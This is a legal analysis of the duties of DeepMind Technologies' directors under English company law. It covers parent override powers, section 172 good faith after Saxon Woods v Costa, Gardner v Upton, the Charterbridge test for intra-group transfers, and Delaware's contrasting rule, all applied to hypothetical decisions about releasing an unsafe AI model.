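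Appointing extra directors may be the least dramatic option. DeepMind Holdings could appoint three new directors in a single morning. Under the model articles, any director can call a board meeting on reasonable notice, with no fixed minimum. The quorum is two, so Yi and Bohan could not stop the meeting by staying away. If they objected that Google employees had a personal interest in a transfer to Google and so should not vote, the shareholder could disapply that rule by ordinary resolution under model article 14.

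Part 10 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires the company to tell Companies House about any change of directors, but new directors can start work before their names appear on the register.

DeepMind's case is complicated because DeepMind Holdings is also a company and has to make decisions through its directors. Companies House's *People for DeepMind Holdings Limited* lists two directors, Yi and Paul Manicle, who was briefly a director of DeepMind Technologies in 2015. If Yi opposed the transfer on DeepMind Technologies' board, he would presumably not want to vote on DeepMind Holdings' board to remove himself. Under the model articles, he could leave that board without a quorum by staying away.

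Alphabet would then have to start one level higher, at DeepMind Holdings. That company's shareholder could add directors to its board, and the enlarged board could then replace the directors of DeepMind Technologies. If the right people were available to sign, both steps might still take only a day.

A refusal could still have some effect. Senior people at Alphabet would have to override the directors deliberately, and they might reconsider after reading the reasons. Yi and Bohan could also resign and explain why, subject to their duties of confidentiality. But these effects depend on persuasion and embarrassment. The directors cannot legally stop a sole shareholder from removing them unless the articles specially protect them.

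### The articles DeepMind has filed

DeepMind Technologies began on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited, according to Companies House. The model articles were in force by then, but the company filed its own memorandum and articles on 8 March 2011, less than two weeks after it issued new shares. Companies House lists a further resolution on the articles on 27 January 2012. Start-ups often change their articles when they raise money, because investors want rights that the model articles do not give them.

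The next changes came with Google's takeover in January 2014, when Google altered both the board and the company's constitution within about a week. Companies House lists resolutions filed on 23, 27 and 31 January, all labelled as concerning the memorandum or articles. The last is also labelled as concerning the appointment of a director on 24 January, the day the six old directors resigned and Google's three joined the board.

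The labels do not show whether the articles include model article 4 or let the shareholder remove directors by notice. If the articles already give DeepMind Holdings these powers, it could use them immediately. If not, it could add them by special resolution and use them the same day, unless the relevant articles are entrenched.

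## Promoting the success of a company with one shareholder

The directors of a subsidiary make its decisions until the parent overrides them. Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires the directors to do what they believe, in good faith, will best help the company succeed for the benefit of its members as a whole. DeepMind Technologies' only member is DeepMind Holdings, so Yi and Bohan have to decide what success means for a company inside a much larger group, and whether avoiding an AI disaster is part of it.

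### What the words of section 172 mean

The *Companies Act 2006* does not define success. According to its official notes, the director decides in good faith both what success is and how to achieve it. GC100's *Guidance on Directors’ Duties* (2018), written by senior lawyers and company secretaries at large listed companies, says that success for most commercial companies means creating value over the long term. But a company in a declining market might succeed by shrinking in an orderly way.

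Profit is an especially poor measure of success for DeepMind Technologies because the group sets the prices the company charges. Yi and Bohan could reasonably define success as producing good research, keeping talented people on the company's projects, or avoiding serious trouble.

In a company with many shareholders, the phrase "members as a whole" stops directors from favouring one faction. DeepMind Technologies has a single shareholder, DeepMind Holdings, so its directors only need to consider what benefits that shareholder. Because DeepMind Holdings is a holding company, most of what benefits it will also benefit Google LLC and Alphabet above it. However, the directors' job is to make DeepMind Technologies succeed, and the shareholder benefits through that success.

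The directors must also "have regard" to the six matters that DeepMind's yearly statement covers, such as long-term consequences and the effect on the community. They do not have to balance these against the company's interests. GC100 advises directors to weigh everything relevant and then choose what they think will best promote the company's success, even if some people lose out.

According to the official notes, paying "lip service" to the six matters is not enough, and directors will often need to act on them. The duty of care in section 174 applies to how they do this. But a director who acted in good faith is not liable for skipping a step that would have made no difference to the decision.

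If tests showed that a new model could help people make biological weapons, Yi and Bohan would have to think seriously about the long-term consequences, the effect on the community and the damage to the company's reputation. They could also consider the danger in its own right, because the Act lets directors take account of other matters. They could still approve the model if they honestly believed that was best for the company.

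Directors owe the section 172 duty only to their company, so the six matters do not create a duty to the public. Someone injured by an AI system could not sue Yi and Bohan for giving too little thought to the community. Even a shareholder would find such a claim difficult. ClientEarth, an environmental group that held shares in Shell, tried to sue Shell's directors over climate policy and failed. Other laws protect the public more directly, and GC100 notes that the section 172 duty does not excuse breaking them. The section 172 duty is also subject to the duty to consider creditors when a company is close to insolvency.

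### Why courts defer to directors

Judges are reluctant to decide whether a business decision was good for a company. The classic authority is *Re Smith and Fawcett Ltd* (1942), in which directors had refused to register a share transfer under articles that gave them an "absolute and uncontrolled discretion" to refuse. Lord Greene said that directors must do what they consider, "not what a court may consider", to be in the company's interests. They must also not act for a "collateral purpose", such as using a power over share transfers to settle a private quarrel.

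Courts now apply this principle to all of a board's discretionary powers. Lord Briggs explained in *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Costa (Appellant)* (2026) that the people who write a company's constitution normally give business decisions to the board alone. A judge who substituted a different decision would be taking over the board's job.

In *Regentcrest plc v Cohen*, reported in 2001, a company in liquidation sued two directors over their votes for a board resolution. Mr Justice Jonathan Parker said the issue was whether each director honestly believed the decision was in the company's interests, not whether the judge agreed. Serious harm to the company would make an honest belief harder to prove but would not change the test. He also quoted an earlier judge's remark that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" has not been unfaithful. An incompetent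 director may still breach the separate duty of care.

This protection depends on the director having made a judgment. If a director signs every document the parent sends without considering whether it is good for the subsidiary, there is no honest belief for a court to respect. The court will then normally apply the Charterbridge test, which is whether an honest and intelligent director could reasonably have believed the transaction was for the subsidiary's benefit. A careless director can pass this test if the decision happened to be defensible.

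If Yi and Bohan transferred a risky model after reading the test results and discussing the danger, a court would probably leave their decision alone. Their decision would be harder to defend if they signed without finding out whether anyone had tested the model, and they might also have breached section 174.

### Saxon Woods v Costa

Spring Media Investments Limited owned a group that did creative work for fashion, beauty and luxury brands. Francesco Costa chaired its board and held a large indirect stake. Saxon Woods Investments held about 22% of the shares. In 2016 the company and all its shareholders agreed to work together in good faith towards selling the business by 31 December 2019.

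The other directors left the sale to Costa, who thought waiting would bring a much better price. He kept nearly everyone else out of the process and rebuffed directors who asked about it. He let the board think the company was keeping to the agreement, although he knew his instructions to the company's advisers did not provide for a sale by the deadline. In September 2019 the investor Metric expressed interest in buying the whole company for $110 million, but the company never seriously responded.

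Costa got the delay he wanted. The pandemic then badly damaged the business and destroyed the chance of a good sale. Saxon Woods asked the High Court, under rules that protect shareholders from unfair treatment, to make Costa buy its shares.

In *Saxon Woods Investments Limited v Francesco Costa & Ors* (2024), the trial judge, Simon Gleeson, found that Costa had misled the board and treated Saxon Woods unfairly, but sincerely thought the delay would help everyone. Gleeson imagined him thinking of the investors, "they will thank me in the long run". Following *Regentcrest*, he held that a director with this belief had not breached section 172. He ordered Costa to buy the shares only if a later hearing showed that the company would otherwise have received a final offer of more than $75 million, after debt, by the end of 2019.

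The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Saxon Woods v Costa* (2025). It said Gleeson's approach would make the words "in good faith" meaningless, since a director could lie to the whole board as long as he believed in his goal. The court held that good faith includes honesty, and it took its test of honesty from *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). Under that test, a court first works out what the person knew and believed, then decides whether ordinary decent people would consider the conduct honest. Costa had been dishonest by that standard.

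The judges' second reason was that the company and all its members had agreed that success meant a sale on the best available terms by the end of 2019 or very soon afterwards. Costa knew this and worked against it. The judges ordered him to buy Saxon Woods' shares at their value on 31 December 2019, whether or not anyone would have made an offer.

Costa appealed to the Supreme Court, where his lawyers relied partly on grammar. In section 172(1), "in good faith" comes straight after "he considers", so it might describe only how a director thinks. Lord Briggs conceded that strict grammar might support this reading, but he and the four other judges rejected it on 14 July 2026.

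Lord Briggs gave three main reasons. Before 2006, judges had considered whether directors acted loyally as well as what they believed. The other general duties support a system in which the board runs the company together, and secret campaigns by individual directors would undermine that system. He also found it hard to believe that the Act's drafters wanted directors to think in good faith but did not mind how they acted.

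The duty of good faith therefore applies to how directors act as well as what they believe. A director who disagrees with the board must tell the other directors, and must not secretly pursue a strategy other than the one they chose. Costa hid his plan from the company by hiding it from his colleagues, whom Lord Briggs called "the human manifestation of the Company".

This was a broader basis for the result than the Court of Appeal's. The *Ivey* test is useful for people who owe each other no special loyalty, but a director already owes loyalty to the company. Dishonesty may be evidence of disloyalty, but a court can find a breach without applying the *Ivey* test.

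Lord Briggs declined to decide whether the Court of Appeal's second reason was right. He thought a company's agreement to follow a strategy could not completely stop its directors from reconsidering that strategy, because new circumstances might require them to change course, even if that meant breaking a contract.

This open question matters for a wholly owned subsidiary because its one shareholder does not have to negotiate with other shareholders about what success means. Suppose DeepMind Technologies and DeepMind Holdings signed an agreement making fast delivery of new models the company's goal. Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, the agreement might bind Yi and Bohan to that goal. Lord Briggs's more cautious view would let them reconsider the goal if safety tests revealed something nobody had expected when the companies signed.

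### Gardner Aerospace v Upton

Four months before the Supreme Court decided Costa's appeal, the High Court ruled on a director who had worked against his company's owner and claimed to be worried about national security. Gardner makes aerospace parts, some with military uses. Ligeance, a Chinese listed company, bought Gardner's holding company in 2017 and controlled its board by appointing special directors with a casting vote. In January 2022 Ligeance agreed to a deal that would raise a Chinese state-owned fund's stake in it from 14% to 32%. The deal needed a national security review by the UK government.

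Gardner's directors wanted the government to approve the deal because it would help Gardner refinance its bank loans and clear its debt to Ligeance. If the deal failed, Gardner might become insolvent. Antony Upton, the interim chief executive, told the board on 1 April that approval was the "best case", although he had already been lobbying MPs to have the deal refused. A week later he wrote to officials suggesting that the government make Ligeance sell Gardner.

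Upton also encouraged possible buyers and gave Gardner's bank an unduly bleak picture of its funding. In July, after a new chief executive had taken over, Upton wrote to the officials again from his personal email account and exaggerated several security problems. When the new chief executive asked for the letter, Upton gave him a heavily edited version and passed it off as the original.

Gardner sued Upton, and in *Gardner Aerospace Holdings Limited & Anor v Antony John Upton*, Mr Justice Richard Smith (2026) held that he had breached sections 171, 172 and 175, as well as his employment contract. Upton had hoped that a new owner would keep him on, and had concealed his plan from a board that would have stopped it. The judge made no finding on the duty of care and left any later trial to decide whether the breaches had caused loss.

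Some of the judge's findings would help a director who dissented more honestly than Upton. The judge accepted that Upton reasonably and genuinely believed the deal was a risk to national security, but found that this was not why Upton acted. He also agreed that Gardner's interests were not necessarily the same as those of its owner, Ligeance, so a director could serve Gardner well while harming Ligeance. Upton did not breach his duties merely by telling officials about national security concerns or Chinese state control.

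The government also concluded that the deal created a security risk. In October 2022 it imposed conditions, including a government observer on the board and limits on what Gardner could share with its owner. Upton was at least partly right about the danger, but that did not excuse his conduct.

A director who feared a disaster and had nothing to gain personally would have a better case than Upton. But after *Saxon Woods*, hiding a campaign from the board would probably be a breach of duty even if the director's motives were entirely good.

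### What a director can do about an unsafe model

Suppose DeepMind Technologies is about to transfer a model it owns to Google LLC. Bohan believes the model could help someone start a pandemic, but Yi thinks the risk is acceptable.

Bohan should first raise the objection with the board. *Saxon Woods* makes this part of a director's duty, at least when the disagreement is about how to make the company succeed. Bohan could ask for the full test results, propose a delay, and explain how a disaster would hurt the company. Even if this did not persuade Yi, nobody could later accuse Bohan of the kind of secrecy Costa practised.

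Bohan could also ask for the objection and the reasons for it to go into the minutes, which a company must keep for at least ten years. The minutes would then show that Bohan had considered the risk, and anyone who read them would find it harder to say later that they had received no warning, though the objection would not stop the transfer. If the minutes left it out, Bohan could email it to Yi.

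A director who honestly believes the transfer would damage the company's success should vote no, because voting yes would breach section 172. On a board of two, one vote against leaves no majority in favour. However, the model articles give the chair a casting vote, so if DeepMind's articles do the same, the outcome could depend on who chairs the meeting.

A director's reason for voting against the transfer matters. If Bohan thought the transfer would be good for both the company and its owner, but voted against it solely to protect the public, the vote would be hard to reconcile with section 172. An illegal transfer would be different. Even Costa's barrister accepted in the Court of Appeal that a director's duty could never require unlawful conduct.

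If Bohan loses the vote, the board's decision stands. Bohan can still ask the board to reconsider, or openly take the matter to DeepMind Holdings and senior people at Alphabet, who may not know about the danger and, unlike Bohan, can stop the model everywhere in the group.

Taking advice would help at any of these stages. The duty of care sets a minimum standard for everyone who does a director's job, and a higher one for directors with special knowledge. Smith explained that a court will find a breach only if no reasonably diligent director with the relevant knowledge and skill could have acted in the same way. A director without technical training does not have to evaluate an AI model personally, but should find someone who can. Google's lawyers might have divided loyalties in a dispute with Google, so Bohan may want an independent lawyer. The test results are probably confidential, so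 it would be safest to get the board's agreement before involving outside scientists.

Resigning would free Bohan from responsibility for later decisions, and might embarrass Alphabet if the reasons became public. But it would remove the only director who objected, and Alphabet could appoint a more agreeable replacement. Under section 170(2) of the *Companies Act 2006*, some duties continue after a director leaves. Bohan could not, for example, exploit information from DeepMind's board to start a competing business, and would probably have to keep the company's secrets too.

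Reporting the danger to a regulator is riskier, but the Gardner judgment leaves some room for it. Upton got into trouble because he exaggerated, acted in secret and used his letters to pursue a plan of his own. *Directors' duties and conflicts of interest* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, draws a stricter lesson, advising directors to disclose all material communications with government bodies to the board and get its authorisation. This advice is sensible in most cases, but the judge did not set such a broad rule. The advice would also be little use to a director whose colleagues wanted to keep a danger quiet.

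A careful director would normally tell the board about the report, stick to what the evidence supports, and ask for no personal benefit. If an authority legally compels a director to give information, the director must answer accurately, but Smith held that this obligation did not excuse Upton's exaggerations. UK whistleblowing law protects many workers who report dangers to health and safety. It might not protect Yi or Bohan, who both live abroad and may not count as the company's workers.

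The regulator would also need some power over the model, because a warning to an authority without that power might achieve little beyond publicity. Upton was writing to officials who could block the deal or attach conditions to it.

The last option is to obstruct the transfer covertly. A director might tell the board safety tests are still running when they have finished, or quietly ask an engineer to delay handing over the files. Costa's case shows that this is a breach even if the director sincerely believes everyone will be better off.

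The Court of Appeal said that deliberately deceiving a board must "either always or almost always" breach section 172, and did not rule out an exception in extraordinary circumstances. Preventing a pandemic would be extraordinary, but Lord Briggs set out no such exception, and a director would be unwise to rely on one.

Even if Yi and Bohan agreed with each other, they could not safely hide a delay from DeepMind Holdings. The appeal judges treated misleading the shareholders as another way of misleading the company. Refusing openly would be much safer, because a court would probably respect the directors' honest judgment, at least until the shareholder used its powers to override them.

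### How much room section 172 leaves for safety

The argument that section 172 allows directors to put safety first starts from the company's own interests. If a model caused a disaster, victims might sue, governments might restrict the company's work, and researchers might refuse to take part in it. Alphabet would suffer too, so refusing to release the model could benefit the shareholder as well as the company. In the worst case, human extinction, neither the company nor its shareholder would survive.

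A director would not need to prove any of this to a judge. Under *Regentcrest* and *Saxon Woods*, it would normally be enough that the director honestly believed refusing was best for the company and acted on that belief loyally and openly.

Some scholars would give directors still more freedom. Daniel Attenborough, in *Misreading the Directors’ Fiduciary Duty of Good Faith*, accepts that section 172 puts shareholders first, but argues that the older law did not let them alone determine the company's interests. Courts must read section 172 in light of that law, so his argument could help a director who gave more weight to people other than the shareholder.

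The argument from the company's interests is weaker when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing £100 billion of harm to the public, which is an expected harm of £1 billion. DeepMind Technologies had total assets of £687 million at the end of 2024 and made a profit of £174 million that year. If a disaster cost it all those assets and 20 more years of similar profits, it would lose about £4.2 billion, so a 1% chance of disaster is an expected loss of about £42 million. A director who looked only at the company's finances might therefore approve a model that was, on balance, very harmful to the world.

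Alphabet has far more to lose than its subsidiary, so counting Alphabet's losses would strengthen the case for refusing. The case would be stronger the more of the damage Alphabet had to pay for or suffered itself.

Alphabet will also have its own opinion about what benefits it. GC100 tells directors of subsidiaries that they owe their duty to the subsidiary, but that the parent's views are usually "important and proper factors". If Alphabet's leaders had studied the same test results and decided to go ahead, Bohan would have to explain why they had misjudged their own company's interests.

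There could be a good explanation, for example that Alphabet's leaders saw only a summary of the results or were rushing to match a competitor. The Gardner judgment also supports treating the subsidiary's interests as separate from its owner's. But that separation is easier to see at Gardner, which had outside customers and an anxious bank, than at DeepMind Technologies, which earns all its income from the group.

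Section 172 gives an honest director good protection against being second-guessed by a court, but Alphabet could replace the board without going to court, so its view would probably prevail in most real disputes. Yi and Bohan could read identical test results and honestly vote in opposite ways, one for releasing the model and one against, without either breaching section 172.

### Companies with other purposes

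If a company has purposes other than benefiting its members, section 172(2) makes it the directors' duty, to that extent, to achieve those purposes. The official notes to the Act give charities and community interest companies (businesses set up to benefit a community) as examples, but any company can have "unselfish" objectives that take priority over its members' interests. If a company's purposes are mixed, its directors must judge in good faith how far each one applies.

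If safe AI development were one of DeepMind Technologies' purposes, Bohan would no longer have to argue that a disaster would be bad for the shareholder. In the example above, the £1 billion of expected harm to the public could count directly against the model and would easily outweigh a year's profit.

The company's filings describe a mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Bohan might try to rely on this mission, since the official notes leave it to directors to judge in good faith what their company's purposes are. The argument would be weak, because a mission in an annual report is not part of the company's constitution, and this company has paid its shareholder a large dividend. Alphabet could also reply that releasing useful models quickly benefits humanity.

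A more specific purpose in the articles would be much harder to dismiss. DeepMind Holdings could add one by special resolution and, unless the articles entrenched it, remove it the same way.

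## When English law lets directors serve the group

Many of a parent company's requests to a subsidiary are routine, such as to provide a service, lend spare cash or guarantee another group company's bank loan. The subsidiary's directors often agree simply because the group wants it. English law allows this if the transaction also benefits the subsidiary. Unlike some other countries, England has no general doctrine that lets directors put the group interest (the combined interest of the parent and its companies) ahead of their own company's.

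### Why benefit to the group is not enough

Yeung's *Corporate Groups* describes how the law treats each company in a group as separate, while the people who control the group make decisions for it as a single unit. They can also run the companies more like independent firms that trade with one another. On paper, DeepMind Technologies' service contracts resemble trade between independent firms, but Alphabet controls both parties.

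English judges once came close to treating a group as one business. In a 1976 case about compensation for a food distributor, Lord Denning said the subsidiaries were "bound hand and foot to the parent company" and looked at the group as a whole. According to Valsan, later courts confined that decision to its unusual facts, and the Court of Appeal rejected the broader idea in *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990). These cases were not about directors' duties, but if Denning's view had prevailed, the directors of a subsidiary could have argued that it had no interests apart from its parent's.

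The Court of Appeal took the same view in *TAQA Bratani Ltd v Fujairah Oil and Gas UK LLC* (2025), which the High Court quoted in *Garden House Software Ltd v Marsh and Ors* (2026). Lady Justice Falk said the company's own perspective was the "correct, and only, lens" for judging whether a transaction could reasonably have seemed beneficial to it. She was applying a defence in insolvency law, but she relied on the general principle that each company has its own interests and creditors.

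Benefits to the group can still count indirectly. Valsan writes that directors may consider the group's interests when these match the subsidiary's, and may accept a disadvantage to the subsidiary if they can justify it by the long-run benefits to the subsidiary itself. For example, DeepMind Technologies might do a month's unpaid work for Google to keep contracts worth more than £1 billion a year. Its directors could justify this by the contracts' value to DeepMind, but not merely by the work's usefulness to Google.

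### The Charterbridge case

The leading case on directors who think only about the group is *Charterbridge Corporation Ltd v Lloyds Bank*, which the High Court decided in 1969. Pomeroy Developments ran a large group of property companies and set up a separate company for each site. The companies were not its subsidiaries, but they shared shareholders, directors and officers. One of them, Castleford, held a lease that Pomeroy had guaranteed, and Pomeroy sometimes paid the rent.

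In 1960 Pomeroy and two other companies in the group were overdrawn at Lloyds Bank by £22,091. Castleford guaranteed Pomeroy's debts to the bank and handed over the title deeds to its property as security. It later gave the bank a formal charge over the property, which would let the bank recover its money from it. Neither the group's officers nor the bank considered whether any of this was good for Castleford itself.

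Castleford then agreed to sell the property to Charterbridge for more than £30,000. Charterbridge paid £20,000 in advance, but the bank still had its charge. Charterbridge asked the court to declare the charge void, arguing that Castleford had no power to create it for purposes outside its own business.

Mr Justice Pennycuick rejected that argument, which was enough to decide the case, but he also considered whether the directors had acted for Castleford's benefit. Charterbridge said they could not have, because they had never thought about Castleford separately. The judge thought this too strict, since it could void a transaction that was good for the company. The bank said it was enough that the directors had considered the group as a whole. The judge rejected that too, because directors are "not entitled to sacrifice the interest of that company", which is obvious when the company has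 its own creditors.

His solution is now called the Charterbridge test. If the directors did not consider their own company's interests, the court asks whether an "intelligent and honest man in the position of a director" could reasonably have believed, in all the circumstances, that the transaction was for the company's benefit. Pennycuick thought such a director of Castleford could have believed this. Castleford relied on Pomeroy for office support, the guarantee of its lease and sometimes its rent, and might have lost all of these if Pomeroy had collapsed.

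The test is fairly generous to directors. It depends on what a reasonable director *could* have believed, so a transaction can pass even if most directors would have refused it. However, the belief must be that the transaction would benefit the subsidiary.

### The test in later cases

Pennycuick's remarks on directors' duties were not necessary to his decision, so they did not bind later judges, but judges adopted the test anyway. The legal database vLex lists 120 cases that refer to *Charterbridge Corporation Ltd v Lloyds Bank Ltd*.

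In *Facia Footwear Ltd v Hinchliffe*, reported in 1998, the administrators of a failed shoe retailer challenged payments it had made to other companies in its group. The group had been in serious financial trouble, and the directors said that keeping it going offered the best hope for the retailer too. The judge refused to rule against the directors without a full trial. He thought their argument might succeed, although they also had to consider the retailer's creditors.

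In *Extrasure Travel Insurances Ltd v Scattergood* (2002), the judge held that the directors had breached their duty by moving £200,000 from Extrasure to another company in its group, which needed the money to pay a creditor. The directors claimed to have believed that the transfer was good for Extrasure, but the judge did not accept that they had honestly believed it.

In *Colin Gwyer & Associates Ltd v London Wharf (Limehouse) Ltd*, also from 2002, the judge extended the test beyond corporate groups to a board's decision to settle a legal dispute. Because the company was insolvent, the judge asked what an honest and intelligent director could have believed after taking its creditors into account.

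These cases predate the Companies Act 2006. The duty in section 172 of that Act depends on what the director "considers" in good faith, and the section has no rule for a director who did not consider the company at all. The Charterbridge test, which comes from the older case law behind the duty, covers that situation.

Courts have kept using the Charterbridge test since the Act came into force. A deputy judge applied it in *Re HLC Environmental Projects Ltd* (2013), and said that an objective test should also apply when directors unreasonably overlook a very important interest, such as that of a large creditor. The High Court restated the Charterbridge test in *CSB 123 Ltd, Re* (2021), where a liquidator accused the fashion stylist Caroline Stanbury of transferring a company's business to connected parties for nothing. The claims failed, and the law firm Ashfords concluded in *Failed claims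 against a director* (2022) that professional advice can be crucial to a director's defence.

The test therefore still applies, but only as a fallback. A court would apply it if Yi and Bohan had thought only about Alphabet, but normally not if they had honestly considered DeepMind Technologies' own interests.

### Guarantees, loans and transfers

A subsidiary that guarantees another company's debt receives no money for the risk unless it charges a fee. Its benefit is usually indirect, as Castleford's was. A court would consider how much the subsidiary depends on the borrower, how likely the borrower is to default, and whether the subsidiary could afford to pay.

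DeepMind Technologies could easily justify guaranteeing a £100 million loan to Google LLC, a rich company that has promised to support it. A £5 billion guarantee for a struggling sister company it did no business with would be much harder to justify. The guarantee would be nine times DeepMind Technologies' net assets of £556 million, and it is hard to see what the company would gain.

Low-interest loans to the group raise similar questions, except that the subsidiary hands over its money at once. In 2024, DeepMind Technologies earned £11.1 million in interest on loans to the group. Other Alphabet companies owed it £332 million at the start of the year and £459 million at the end. Dividing the interest by the average of those two balances gives a rate of about 2.8%. The Bank of England's main interest rate was between 4.75% and 5.25% that year.

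The interest rate on the loans may have been higher than this suggests, because the company may have charged no interest on part of the £459 million, such as unpaid service fees. In return, the company paid no interest on the £118 million it owed other group companies, and it had Google's promise of support. An honest and intelligent director could reasonably accept a low interest rate as part of that arrangement, provided the borrowers were likely to repay.

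Free transfers are the hardest to justify because the subsidiary permanently gives up something it owns. In the Garden House case, Serisys Limited, a small company, employed six developers in Watford who worked on financial software called Adypt. In August 2017, Serisys transferred all its rights in the software to a new sister company in Hong Kong and received only a one-year licence to use Adypt in return, although one of its two directors, Timothy Marsh, thought the whole product could be worth $100 million.

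Marsh and his fellow director, Nicholas Rowland, said the group needed to own the software in one place so that it could sell licences to banks. The income would help the group fund Serisys Limited. Mr Justice Fancourt accepted that the company needed the group's funding. But he found that the directors had never considered how to promote the company's own success, and had treated it as "a means to an end".

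The judge also found no reasonable grounds for believing that the transfer would benefit the company. Serisys Limited could have licensed its software to a sister company and kept ownership. The directors had not valued what they were giving away or taken legal advice on the transfer, and the company was still in debt to the group afterwards. He concluded that their main reason for the transfer was to protect the software from the company's creditors, whom it could not pay.

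Castleford and Serisys Limited both depended on their groups, so dependence alone does not explain why only Castleford's transaction passed. Castleford's guarantee supported a company that was already helping it. Serisys Limited gave up its only valuable asset, although the group could have sold licences without owning that asset. The group's promise to fund Serisys Limited was also worth little, because the group was not keeping it.

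### Approval by the only shareholder

When the directors of a solvent wholly owned subsidiary act against its interests, the company normally has no claim against them if its parent knows what they are doing and approves. This is because a solvent company's interests are largely those of its members, and the parent is the only member.

The Court of Appeal applied this principle in *Multinational Gas and Petrochemical Co v Multinational Gas and Petrochemical Services Ltd* (1983). Three oil companies jointly owned a business that later failed, and its liquidator sued over decisions he said were negligent. The majority held that the company could not complain about decisions all its shareholders had approved while it was solvent.

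Section 239 of the Companies Act lets members forgive a director's breach of duty. It normally excludes the votes of the director responsible and of members connected with that director, but it preserves the older rule on unanimous consent. DeepMind Holdings could therefore forgive a breach by Yi and Bohan quite easily. It could not do so if DeepMind Technologies were insolvent, or if the transaction unlawfully passed the company's assets to its shareholder.

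The parent has to decide to approve the transaction. Marsh and Rowland sat on the boards of both Serisys Limited and its parent, but the parent's board only "noted" the planned transfer. Fancourt held that this was not approval, and that the parent could not have authorised the breach anyway because Serisys Limited was insolvent. Yi also sits on both DeepMind boards, but his knowledge of a transfer would not by itself show that DeepMind Holdings had agreed to it. A short written resolution would make its agreement clear.

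### DeepMind's service fees and a free model

After the transfer, Serisys Limited's staff continued to develop the software for the software's new owner, which did not pay the company for this work. DeepMind Technologies also does development work for other companies in its group, but it makes a profit. In 2024 its income from them exceeded its administration expenses by about £211 million, or 19%.

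Yi and Bohan could easily justify this arrangement. It covers the company's costs, leaves a profit and gives it work it would struggle to find elsewhere. If the margin had been only 7%, about what it was in 2022, the company would still have earned £78 million more than it spent. Even if the fees had only covered costs, a director might reasonably have accepted them to keep the business going.

The answer would depend partly on whether DeepMind Technologies can enforce its right to be paid. White & Case (2021) stress the value of a service contract between group companies, because without one a company's right to payment may be open to challenge. DeepMind Technologies' accounts refer to service agreements, so it probably has this protection. A court would also consider whether the customers could pay, and whether the fees compensated for any legal risks the company took on.

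Suppose instead that DeepMind Technologies owned an AI model worth £1 billion and gave it to Google LLC for nothing. The £211 million would not automatically count as payment, because the company earned it by providing services. These facts would matter most:

- **Who owned the model.** In the Stanbury case, the judge said the liquidator first had to prove that the assets belonged to the company. If DeepMind's service contracts already gave Google everything the researchers produced, DeepMind Technologies would have nothing to give away, and the fees would be the price of the model.
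- **What the company received in return.** Google might promise more work, cancel a debt or let the company keep using the model. A binding promise would be better evidence of a benefit than a hope that Google would be grateful.
- **Whether Google needed to own it.** As in the Garden House case, a licence might have given the group what it wanted while the subsidiary kept ownership.
- **Whether the company could still pay its creditors.** If it could not, the directors would have much more difficulty defending the gift, and the shareholder's approval would not protect them.
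- **What the directors and the shareholder decided.** Minutes showing that Yi and Bohan had valued the model and considered the company's interests would help them, as would valid approval from DeepMind Holdings.

The gift would probably fail the Charterbridge test if the company got nothing in return. But Yi and Bohan would probably not be liable if the company was solvent, DeepMind Holdings had approved the transfer, and the transfer was otherwise lawful.

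### A subsidiary with one customer and one funder

DeepMind Technologies depends on Alphabet companies for its income and funding, and it has few outside creditors. At the end of 2024 it owed £131 million, including £118 million to other group companies and £8 million to trade suppliers.

If DeepMind Technologies helped the group at its own expense, hardly anyone outside Alphabet would lose money, as long as the company stayed solvent. Fancourt made a similar point about Serisys Limited, whose interests differed from its parent's only because it was insolvent. DeepMind Technologies had assets worth far more than its debts, so its financial interests will rarely conflict with the group's.

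DeepMind Technologies' dependence on the group also gives its directors a reason to agree to the group's requests. If Google asked for a model and Yi and Bohan feared that refusing would lose the company more than £1 billion of annual income, they could honestly conclude that handing over the model was best for the company, even if they would have refused the same request from an outside customer.

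An exception could be a transfer that left DeepMind Technologies facing lawsuits over a model while Google LLC took the profits. Yi and Bohan could then insist on a fair price and a promise from Google to cover any claims. Alphabet could agree to both at little cost, since the money would stay within the group. These terms would deal with the financial objection without making the model any safer. Selling a dangerous model at a fair price could therefore pass the Charterbridge test more easily than giving away a harmless one.

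## How other countries treat directors of subsidiaries

DeepMind Technologies is an English company, so English law sets its directors' duties even though its ultimate parent is American. If Alphabet had put the same research into a company formed in Delaware, Germany or Australia, the directors would owe different duties. Some countries let a subsidiary's directors act in the parent's interests, and in Germany the directors must sometimes obey the parent's orders even when those orders harm the subsidiary.

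Suppose a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary owns a new AI model, and its parent tells it to release the model to the public. The subsidiary's directors expect the release to earn their company £500 million, but they think it is unsafe because the model could help someone make a biological weapon. No statute or regulator forbids the release. In England, the directors would have to judge whether the release was good for their own company, and the parent could then overrule or replace them.

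### Delaware

The basic rule in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* is much the same as in English law. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of a corporation's business, unless the statute or its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. According to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Under the business judgment rule, courts normally leave a decision alone if the directors made it in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest.

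When a corporation has only one stockholder, these duties mostly favour the parent. The leading case began in 1986, when the pipeline company Panhandle decided to spin off Anadarko, its wholly owned oil and gas producer, by giving Anadarko's shares to Panhandle's stockholders. Before the spin-off, Panhandle wanted to rewrite the contracts between the two companies. Anadarko later complained that the new terms made it accept less than ten cents on the dollar for Panhandle's past obligations. It also had to cover a possible liability of up to several billion dollars to Algeria's state oil company.

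Anadarko's board met on 30 September, the day before the spin-off. The company's general counsel warned that approving unfair contracts would breach a duty to the incoming stockholders. James Rodgers, the only director with no ties to Panhandle, voted against every change, and Robert Allison, who sat on both companies' boards, opposed nearly all of them. Three Panhandle executives outvoted them and then resigned. The new board voted unanimously to cancel the contracts, and Anadarko sued.

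Justice Walsh (1988) ruled against Anadarko in *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp*, writing that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it "in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders". Panhandle still owned all of Anadarko on the day of the vote, so the directors owed no duty to the people who would own it a day later. Walsh acknowledged the "obvious one-sidedness" of the contracts, but this did not change the result.

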